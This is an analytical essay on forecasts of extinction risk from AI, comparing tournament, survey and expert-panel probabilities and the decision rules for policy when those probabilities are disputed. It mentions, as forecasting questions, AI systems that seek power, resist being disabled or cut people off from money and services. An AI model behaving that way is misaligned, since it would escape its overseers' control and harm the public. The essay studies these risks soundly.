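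Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of extinction at 1%. She thinks there is a 10% chance of an event that would raise her figure to 5.5%, and she would lower it to 0.5% if the event didn't happen. By the logarithmic rule, learning whether the event happens is worth about 11% as much as learning whether extinction will happen. By the Brier rule, it is worth only about 2%. Because the percentages depend so much on the rule, they are better for ranking questions than for judging how much answering any one of them would settle.

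| Question | Value of information |
|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| AI systems cut off many people in a country from their money, votes, movement, internet, housing or jobs | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% |
| Developers must spend over $5 million trying to disable an AI that seeks power | 1.59% |
| The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor | 0.27% |

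The last question in the table, about the Turing test, was among the most popular AI questions on a forecasting website. It was the second most informative of the ten popular questions that McCaslin and colleagues used for comparison, but it scored less than a twentieth as much as the best question from the interviews. On average, interview questions that would be answered by 2030 were nine times as informative as the popular ones. Passing the Turing test would show that AI can imitate people, and few of these forecasters would change their view of extinction because of that.

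Only eight people rated the questions, and they made many of their judgments very quickly. The superforecasters also preferred questions about actual harm, while the experts were more interested in whether anyone had solved alignment, so there may be no single question that both groups would rate highly.

### Asking researchers

Surveys can reach many more people than tournaments, though each respondent spends much less time on the answer. The political writer Richard Hanania describes a December 2024 survey of researchers on the risk of extinction or extreme disempowerment from AI. A quarter put the risk at 1% or less, the median was 10%, and a quarter put it at 25% or more, with some as high as 100%. He also reproduces an earlier chart of expert estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100. These range from 0.1% to 100% and are spread about evenly on a logarithmic scale, with about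 as many experts between 0.1% and 1% as between 10% and 100%.

The survey's median of 10% may not support Hubinger's claim, because the question included extreme disempowerment, which people could survive. Hanania also gives no deadline for the survey's event, whereas Hubinger was talking about the next decade. A researcher could give the survey's event a probability of 10% and Hubinger's a probability below 1%.

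Who replies also affects the result. Suppose a quarter of all AI researchers are very worried about extinction, and 30% of them answer the survey, while only 10% of the others do. Half of the replies would then come from very worried researchers. They could instead be underrepresented if they were tired of surveys and replied less often than the others. Inviting ten times as many people wouldn't correct this, because the proportions would stay the same.

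The wording of the question can matter even more. In a public survey connected with the 2022 tournament, people gave probabilities about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they answered in percentages. Someone who would have said 1% might have said 1 in 100 million when answering in odds. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, readers disagreed about whether the odds format or the accompanying examples of very rare events caused the difference. A member of the institute's staff expected a smaller effect on the tournament's forecasters, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a tenfold effect would lower a median of 3% to 0.3%.

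Skilled forecasters can be just as divided even when they agree about the wording. Six members of Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group with a strong record, estimated the chance that AI would kill more than a million people within ten years. Their estimates were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. They combined these into 9.7% with a geometric mean, whereas the arithmetic mean would have been 17%. One member put the chance of superintelligence within ten years at about 40% and the chance of a million deaths if it arrived at about 70%, which gives 28%. Another said their estimate wavered between 0.2% and 20%, a range as wide as the gap between many optimists and pessimists.

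### Slow and rapid progress

The institute now also surveys a standing group of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, several times a year. Narayanan advises the project and considers it "extremely valuable", according to the preface to *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the panel's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

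An ordinary p(doom) combines an opinion about how fast AI will advance with one about how dangerous it will be if it does. This survey separated the two. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and the median expert gave an AI catastrophe a 0.08% chance by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid scenario, AI in 2030 matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, and the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%.

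Readers can combine these figures with their own view of how fast AI is moving. Someone who gives the rapid scenario a 30% chance and the slow one 70%, ignoring anything in between, would get 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%, or 4.4% by 2100. The experts gave the rapid scenario a higher risk mainly because faster progress leaves governments and the public less time to adapt. Some thought smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

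The panel also forecast smaller harms, which people can check. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. So although superforecasters gave much lower probabilities to extinction than experts did in 2022, they are not generally complacent about AI.

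Both groups thought there was a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will come by 2031, and an even chance that it will come by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives an overall probability of roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. They thought the most likely causes were errors in systems that run critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks. A power station failure caused by faulty AI software would count, but it would be little evidence of whether a superintelligence would turn on people.

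The experts seem to expect a catastrophe to happen in a different way from ordinary accidents. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would kill about 16 million times as many people as an event with 50 deaths. Yet the probability by 2050 falls only by a factor of about 12, from 62% for the smaller event to 5% for the catastrophe in the rapid scenario. The comparison is rough, because the 62% assumes no scenario and also counts purely financial damage. But if AI disasters became rarer with size as asteroid impacts do, the probability of a catastrophe would be far lower than 5%. If the experts do expect a catastrophe to happen differently, a count of small accidents won't show whether they are right.

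Some of the panel's other forecasts can be checked sooner. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses from cybercrime in 2025. For 2026, the median expert expects $25 billion under slow progress and $31 billion under rapid progress. For 2031, the figures are $46 billion and $70 billion. Experts also gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, but this didn't count because the company had already released them.

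In the institute's similar study of engineered epidemics, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert in biology or biosecurity put the yearly chance that people would cause an epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if language models had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Over ten years, the risk would be about 3% without these abilities and 14% with them. Testers can check directly whether a model has such an ability, but they still can't measure how much it adds to the danger.

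In the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, on which Tetlock has worked, AI systems forecast harms ranging from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the death of 10% of the world's population. Harford reports that they put the chance that AI would cause the largest of these harms below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. They gave an 8.5% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050, more than twice the 3.85% that superforecasters gave in 2022. Language models have probably been trained on the published results of earlier tournaments, so any agreement with the human forecasts would be weak confirmation.

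### The same event, date and condition

Véliz writes in *Prophecy*, as quoted by the Irish Times, that predictions about AI risk are "all over the place because we are clueless". The three forecasts she compared were for different events. A group of nine forecasters gave 30.5% for the death of most of humanity by 2200, while the tournament's figures were 2.1% for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100 and 0.38% for extinction by 2100. People who agreed about everything could still give a different number for each event. The table groups the main forecasts by event.

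| Event | Forecasters | Condition | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity | Superforecasters, 2022 | None | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts, 2022 | None | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Panel experts, 2026 | Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| | Panel experts, 2026 | Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| | AI systems, 2026 | None | under 0.5% | under 5% | – |
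| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters, 2022 | None | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts, 2022 | None | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Experts interviewed for the conditional trees (mean) | None | – | – | 17% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe | Sceptics, 2023 | None | – | – | 0.12% |
| | Worried group, 2023 | None | – | – | 20% |

Some headline figures are less alarming when compared with forecasts of similar events. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports a one-in-five chance that AI will gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions within five years. The figure comes from a study in which researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 risks. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts gave 18 of these risks more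 than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if governments and companies carry on as usual. In that study, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion of damage or the collapse of democratic norms. These figures are closer to the panel's 16% for an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2031 than to its 1% or less for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2030.

The experts interviewed for the conditional trees gave extinction by 2100 a mean probability of 17%, while the tournament's AI experts gave it a median of 3%. Part of the difference may come from comparing a mean with a median. If 16 of the 21 interviewed experts had said 3% and the other five had said 60%, their median would have been 3% and their mean 17%.

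Another difference is harder to explain by definitions. The tournament's AI experts gave an unconditional 12% chance of a catastrophe by 2100. Four years later, the panel's median expert gave 10% even assuming the rapid scenario, and would presumably have given less without that assumption. Progress in AI doesn't easily explain the drop, since it had been faster than the tournament's experts expected. The two groups probably included different kinds of people, and many of the tournament's experts were effective altruists.

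The gap between superforecasters and AI experts also remains when both groups answer the same questions at the same time. It narrowed only a little when they assumed AGI, and their records so far don't show which group to believe. Neither group's estimate is close to Hubinger's 10% within a decade. The AI experts gave extinction by 2050 a 1.1% chance, so anyone who cites expert opinion to support Hubinger's figure has to rely on a more worried group, such as the experts who averaged 17%, and that forecast was for extinction by 2100.

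## How to decide when the probability is disputed

A government can't wait until superforecasters and AI experts agree on whether the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 is 0.38% or 3%. For many decisions, it only needs to know whether the risk is high enough to justify a particular policy, and people whose estimates differ by a factor of eight can agree on that.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a householder can buy a £200 lock that would halve the chance of a £4,000 burglary. The lock is worth its price if the chance of a burglary is above 10%, because half of 10% of £4,000 is £200. If she thinks the chance is 15% and her husband thinks it is 40%, they can buy the lock without settling the argument.

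In general, let C be the cost of a policy, k the share of the risk it removes, L the loss if the disaster happens, and p the probability of the disaster without the policy. The policy prevents an expected loss of p × k × L, so it breaks even at

p = C / (kL).

To apply this to extinction, we have to put a price on lives. American agencies use about $10 million per life when they assess safety rules, which means roughly that 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. If L counts only the about 330 million people in the United States, it comes to $3.3 quadrillion. Suppose a safety programme and a restriction on AI development would each remove a tenth of the risk, so that k is 0.1.

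| Policy | Cost | Break-even probability | At 0.38% | At 3% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety programme | $100 billion | 0.03% | Worth it | Worth it | Worth it |
| Restriction on AI development | $10 trillion | 3% | Not worth it | About even | Worth it |

The median superforecaster and the median AI expert should both support the programme. They disagree about the restriction, which would be worth at most $1.25 trillion if the probability of extinction is 0.38%.

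A reader commenting on Hanania's article thought that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies, since anyone who believed either would want to cut the risk by a few orders of magnitude. That is true of the programme, and it would be true of the restriction if the restriction removed nearly all of the risk, because the break-even probability would then fall to about 0.3%. If the restriction removes only a tenth of the risk, it is worth at most $6.6 trillion to someone who believes the 2% figure and $56 trillion to someone who believes the 17% figure.

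The share k therefore matters as much as p, and two legislators who argue about p(doom) may actually disagree about k. The evidence for k is no better than the evidence for p, because nobody has ever measured how much a government reduced the risk of extinction from AI. If the programme removed 0.5% of the risk instead of 10%, it would break even at a p of 0.6%, and the two groups would disagree about that as well. The share can also be negative. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and if they are right, no p(doom) is high enough to justify the restrictions.

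L is also uncertain. The $10 million comes from what people pay to avoid small risks, but the total is more than 100 times what the American economy produces in a year, so nobody could pay it. L also depends on when extinction would happen. If it would happen fifty years from now, and the government discounts future losses by 2% a year, L shrinks by nearly two-thirds and the break-even probabilities rise to about 0.08% and 8%.

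Restricting AI would do harm mainly by depriving people of its benefits. In slides for a talk, Charles Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford, asked what one-time risk of killing everyone people should accept in exchange for much faster economic growth. If each doubling of income is equally valuable however rich people already are, they should accept a risk of up to 33%. If extra income loses its value faster than that, the acceptable risk falls to 2% or less, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more income. But if AI also halved death rates by curing diseases such as cancer, they should accept about 25% even in this second case. The calculation assumes that people care only about how likely they are to die, not whether cancer or AI kills them. Anyone who also cares whether humanity continues after their own death should accept less.

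### How much Jones would spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will develop AI anyway and asks how much is worth spending to make it safer. He compares AI with Covid-19. Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a disease that killed around 0.3% of people, and many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. But if a life is valued at $10 million, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to remove a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over twenty years, the $100,000 comes to nearly 6% of GDP a year.

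That is the most it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk. Money might remove only part of it, so Jones builds a model in which the risk that remains after spending x is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that money can remove, and α measures how well the money works. In his baseline, δ₀ is 1%, the danger comes once, at the end of ten years, and money can remove half of the risk. Spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. The baseline gives no weight to the lives of future generations. With these assumptions, he finds it best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

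| Change to the baseline | Share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones has no data on how well spending would reduce the risk, so he also tries 10 million random combinations of assumptions. The best amount to spend averages 8.1% of GDP. In about a third of the combinations, the best amount is zero, because the risk is very low or spending does little to reduce it.

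These results don't seem to fit his own simpler calculation. Even on the lower of his two income figures, $56,000 of consumption per person, spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs about $88,000. That cuts the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The likely cause is a unit error in this March 2025 draft, whose model measures the value of a life in years of consumption but counts the cost of spending per ten-year period. If both are in years, the optimal spending at a 1% risk is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile only when the risk over the decade is above about 2.4%, and 15.8% of GDP is optimal at a risk of 10%.

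The random combinations have the same problem, so they only weakly support his conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is usually justified. The simpler calculation still holds. Removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each American, so a safety programme that removed a tenth of the risk for $300 a person, like the one above, would be worth far more than it cost. Whether any real programme would remove that much risk at that price depends, again, on k.

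### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

Following expected value leads to strange decisions when the probability is tiny and the stakes are enormous. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if they doubt that he exists, because any chance of eternal happiness outweighs whatever they give up by believing. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor find the same reasoning among people who count every life that might ever be lived as part of the loss from extinction. This makes L so large that preventing extinction takes priority over everything else. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* objects more generally that once extinction enters a calculation, "almost any cost on the other side becomes tolerable".

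Finite stakes can cause the same problem as infinite ones if they are large enough. In 2007 Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill a number of people too large to write down. The threat is almost certainly empty, but if the number of victims is large enough, even a tiny probability that it is real makes the expected loss far worse than losing five dollars. In Nick Bostrom's 2009 dialogue based on this idea, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward. Whenever Pascal doubts the promise, the mugger offers more.

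Pascal could resist the mugger only if he found him ten times less believable whenever the promise became ten times bigger. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that Pascal should, because very few people can ever decide the fate of a trillion others. Anyone who seems to have that power should therefore suspect a mistake, and suspect it more the larger the number is.

Others would ignore tiny probabilities. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon proposed treating anything less likely than 1 in 10,000 as impossible, because that was about the chance that a man of 56 would die within the day, and such men don't worry about it. But whether a risk is small enough to ignore under this rule depends on the period over which it is measured. A risk of 1 in 1,000 over a year is less than 1 in 300,000 on any one day, so a person who applied Buffon's rule day by day would never act on it.

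Fanaticism, the philosophers' term for letting tiny chances of vast stakes decide everything, is also harder to reject than it looks. Suppose a woman is certain to get an extra year of healthy life. Someone offers to exchange it for a 99% chance of a vastly better prize, and she accepts. He keeps offering vastly better prizes, each with 99% of the previous chance of winning, and she keeps accepting. After 1,375 exchanges she has less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting anything, although each exchange looked like an improvement. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that all three possible responses are unattractive. She must accept the final gamble, refuse some exchange however large the prize, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

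None of this applies to Hubinger's 10%. A 10% chance of dying within ten years is well above most risks that people insure against or pass laws about, and the $10 trillion restriction would be worth its cost at 10% even though L leaves out future generations and everybody outside the United States. Even a 1% chance of a very large loss is an ordinary reason to act, and homeowners buy fire insurance against less. Narayanan and Kapoor include a 1% risk in their warning about Pascal's wager because it would justify drastic policies, but their better objection is that nobody has shown that the risk is 1%.

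A one-in-a-million risk isn't always a Pascalian case either. With L and k as above, it would justify spending up to $330 million, a modest research budget. The argument becomes Pascalian when it relies on both a tiny probability that nobody can support and stakes far beyond the people now alive. Bostrom has estimated that the Earth alone could support at least 10 quadrillion future lives. At $10 million per life, a one-in-a-million risk would justify spending about 90 times what the whole world produces in a year. Even at one in a billion, the $10 trillion restriction would break even. A forecaster working from intuition can't tell a millionth from a billionth, so the decision would depend entirely on the size of the stakes.

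Physicists have sometimes justified a very low probability with calculations. In 1942, scientists on what became the Manhattan Project asked whether an atomic explosion could set off a nuclear reaction in the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reaction could release it. Homeland Security Newswire recommends the same discipline for claims about AI, but no one has equations for superintelligence like the known ones Bethe could use.

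### Choosing without a single probability

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds or can work them out, from uncertainty, where they can't. The owner of a roulette wheel faces risk, while a couple who open the first café on a new housing estate face uncertainty. Followers of Ramsey and de Finetti reply that the couple's choices still reveal a probability, since they would accept some bets on the café's success and refuse others.

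The economist Daniel Ellsberg challenged that reply in 1961 with an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, as if they thought fewer than 30 balls were black. But most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", as if they thought more than 30 were black. No single probability for black fits both choices. People seem to prefer known odds, and Ellsberg didn't think this made them irrational.

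An imprecise probability (a range) can describe such people, but they still need a way to choose. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule in 1989. Under it, a person finds the lowest expected value each option could have across the range, then chooses the option for which that value is highest. In the urn, the chance of drawing black could be anything from 0 to two-thirds, while the chance of drawing red is always one-third. The chance of "black or yellow" is always two-thirds, while "red or yellow" could be as low as one-third. Someone following the rule would therefore bet on red over black and on "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", as most people do.

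A government can also apply the rule to the two policies. The table shows the worst expected loss, including the policy's cost, for a government that thinks the risk is between 0.01% and 3%, and for one that thinks it is between 0.01% and 10%. If a government adopts both policies, the second removes a tenth of the risk that the first leaves.

| Option | Worst case if the risk is at most 3% | Worst case if the risk is at most 10% |
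|---|---|---|
| Neither policy | $99 trillion | $330 trillion |
| Programme only | **$89.2 trillion** | $297.1 trillion |
| Restriction only | $99.1 trillion | $307 trillion |
| Both | $90.3 trillion | **$277.4 trillion** |

The first government should adopt only the programme, and the second should adopt both policies. The programme is the right choice on either range, as it was with single probabilities. Whether to adopt the restriction now depends on where the range should end, which is still disputed.

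The main weakness of the worst-case rule is that only the top of the range affects the decision, because the expected loss always grows with the risk. A government that thinks the risk is between 0.01% and 10% acts like one that is sure it is 10%. If officials include every expert's estimate to be fair, Yampolskiy's 99.99% will decide the policy by itself. They could exclude his estimate for lack of evidence, but then they need a standard of evidence, and few of the other estimates would meet a strict one.

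Caution can also be a reason not to restrict AI. Suppose the government thinks the restriction might increase the risk by 5%, for example by driving development to less careful countries. If the risk is at most 10%, the worst case for adopting both policies rises to about $322 trillion, which makes the programme alone the best choice. Both sides of the debate over restricting AI can claim to be preparing for the worst, because one is uncertain about the risk (p) and the other about the restriction's effect on it (k).

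Another odd result of the rule is that it can make free information unwelcome. Suppose a woman can pay £40 for a ticket that pays £100 if a fair coin lands heads. The ticket is worth £50 to her, so she wants it. A friend who has seen the coin offers to tell her whether it "matched" a horse race she knows nothing about. It matched if the coin landed heads and the horse Daisy won, or if it landed tails and Daisy lost. If he says they matched, the chance of heads is now the same as the chance that Daisy won, which for all she knows could be anything from 0 to 1. If he says they didn't match, it is the chance that Daisy lost, which is just as unknown. Either way, the ticket's worst-case value falls to £0 and she refuses it, so she would rather not be told.

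The statistician Leonard Savage suggested a less pessimistic rule, which is to choose the option you could regret least. Suppose a government has already adopted the programme and thinks the risk is between 0.01% and 6%. If it adds the restriction and the risk is really 0.01%, it has wasted nearly $10 trillion. If it doesn't and the risk is really 6%, it has missed a net gain of about $7.8 trillion. The government should therefore leave the restriction out under Savage's rule, but adopt it under Gilboa and Schmeidler's. If the range went up to 10%, the missed gain would be $19.7 trillion and both rules would favour the restriction. Savage's rule accounts for the cost of a needless restriction, but someone still has to decide where the range ends.

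### What a government can justify to its citizens

Narayanan and Kapoor think a better decision rule would not address the main problem, because a government must be able to explain its decisions to the people they harm. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A Kentucky Derby tipster doesn't have to explain his odds, because people can ignore them. But someone whose business depends on open-weight models can't ignore a law against releasing them, so she is entitled to know where the probability used to justify that law came from.

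They put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, and say they would examine low estimates just as closely if anyone used them to justify restricting freedom. Their claim is narrower than it sounds, because they don't object to academics forecasting extinction or to companies using the forecasts in their own decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that officials can use such numbers well. Lina Khan, when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would call someone an optimist only if their figure were about a thousandth of that. They think experts turn vague fears into precise numbers, which officials then turn back into vague fears. They would prefer a plain statement that the experts are worried.

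Instead of restrictions, they want policies that do more good than harm even if the risk of extinction is negligible. The break-even formula can include this. If a policy also brings other benefits worth B, it breaks even at

p = (C − B) / (kL),

and if B is at least as large as C, it is worth having at any probability. If the $100 billion programme strengthened computer security and halved the cybercrime losses that the FBI records, nearly $21 billion in 2025, it would save about $105 billion over ten years and pay for itself. Nobody would have to agree about superintelligence first.

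Their follow-up essay, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, gives pandemic preparation as an example of a good policy that governments neglect. In 2019, a report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people, and said that most countries could prepare for $1 to $2 per person a year. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to expected-value calculations here. Even if a life is worth only $1 million and preparation prevents a tenth of the deaths, spending $16 billion a year pays for itself if such a pandemic happens about once in 300 years. The influenza of 1918 killed around 50 million people, so history supports a probability at least that high. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such a calculation for extinction from AI because no comparable record exists.

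One reader replied that uncertainty also means the risk could be high. If policies should be worthwhile even when the risk is negligible, he asked, "shouldn't we also make sure" that they help when it is high? The computer-security programme might pay for itself and still reduce the risk only from 10% to 9.9%, but a government that considered only low estimates would think it had done enough.

Another reply is that doing nothing also depends on an estimate. A legislature that rejects the $100 billion programme as too expensive is acting as if p × k were below 0.003%. That could mean that the risk is below 0.03%, or that the programme would remove less than a tenth of it, but the legislature has no better evidence for either belief than the experts have for theirs. This reply is strong against someone who says the numbers are too uncertain to justify spending money. It is weaker against Narayanan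 and Kapoor's objection to restrictions, because a state can have reasons for not imposing them that don't depend on probability. A court, for example, acquits a defendant even if it thinks he is 60% likely to be guilty.

The comparison with a court assumes that only the state imposes anything on people. If AI is dangerous, the companies that build it expose everyone to that danger, and they haven't justified that to everyone either. Véliz, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Prophecy*, told The Irish Times that the people who carry most of the risk don't make the decisions, and compared those who gamble with other people's lives to the bankers in the 2008 financial crisis. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that somebody must first show there is a danger. So the dispute is partly over who should bear the burden of proof while the evidence is poor, and no forecast can settle that.

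A low forecast may also assume that governments will adopt the policies it is used to argue against. Another of Hanania's readers suspected that some optimistic forecasters expect governments to ban or severely curb dangerous AI. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 0.1% with strong regulation and 1.5% without it, and thinks strong regulation is 80% likely. Her overall figure is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 1.5%, or 0.38%, the same as the superforecasters' median. A legislator who quotes that figure as a reason not to regulate has misread it, because the p in the break-even formula is the risk without the policy, which she puts at 1.5%. Nobody knows how many of the tournament's superforecasters reasoned like this. The AI experts may have allowed for regulation too, in which case their 3% also understates the risk without it.

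### Predictions as power

Véliz (2026) objects to letting these predictions frame the decision. In *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, posted a week after Coxon's resignation, she argues that predictions are never facts, but at best educated guesses and more often delusions or "power plays in disguise". She thinks many contain hidden orders. An executive who says his product will be the most important in history wants people to buy it, and if they do, the prediction comes true. Another may frighten people into giving him more power because he promises to control the thing he is building. She calls believing such people uncritically "obeying in advance", a phrase she takes from the historian Timothy Snyder.

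She advises asking who is making a prediction, who benefits if others believe it, and what data it came from. She thinks only human beings are moral agents, so people should ask what future they want to live in and how dangerous the companies that make and use AI are, rather than how dangerous AI is. She wants people to demand AI that uses less energy, makes fewer things up and respects their privacy, but she doesn't want to stop AI or slow it down.

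Véliz is surely right that some predictions help bring about what they predict. Her book also covers the algorithms that influence decisions on jobs, healthcare and finance, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *New book by Dr Carissa Véliz explores the power of prediction*. If a lender's software predicts that a borrower will default, the lender charges him more interest. That makes him more likely to default, so the forecast looks accurate partly because the lender acted on it.

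A p(doom) doesn't fit this pattern well. People who warn of extinction mostly want others to prevent it, and nobody gains from being proved right. Still, a warning could increase the danger. Véliz told The Irish Times that panic increases it, because frightened people may be paralysed or may hand power to those who don't deserve it. Governments might also decide that they must get such a powerful technology before their rivals do. Suppose a warning has a 30% chance of leading to rules that halve the risk, a 10% chance of starting a race that doubles it, and otherwise no effect. The expected risk falls by only 5%. If the chance of a race were 20% instead, the warning would increase the expected risk.

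Véliz's claim that predictions are not facts is a weaker objection to forecasting than she suggests. The Philosopher's *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026), a review of her book, objects that two plus two will still equal four tomorrow, which seems to be both about the future and true. Forecasters don't need to settle this, because a forecast can be useful even if nothing is yet true about tomorrow's weather. A farmer who hears that there is a 90% chance of rain tomorrow does well to bring in the hay, and he can check the next day whether it rained. The trouble with a p(doom) is that it lacks evidence and can't be checked later. Véliz makes this criticism too, and it doesn't depend on whether there are facts about the future.

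Anyone who has to decide also needs estimates. Véliz has written that the superforecasters are "probably closer to an accurate prediction" than a more pessimistic group, so she judges some guesses about extinction to be better than others. She also wants to redirect AI instead of slowing it down, which makes most sense if the risk of extinction is low. If the risk were 10% within a decade, the $10 trillion restriction would be worth its cost on the assumptions above, regardless of who had an interest in claiming that the risk was that high.
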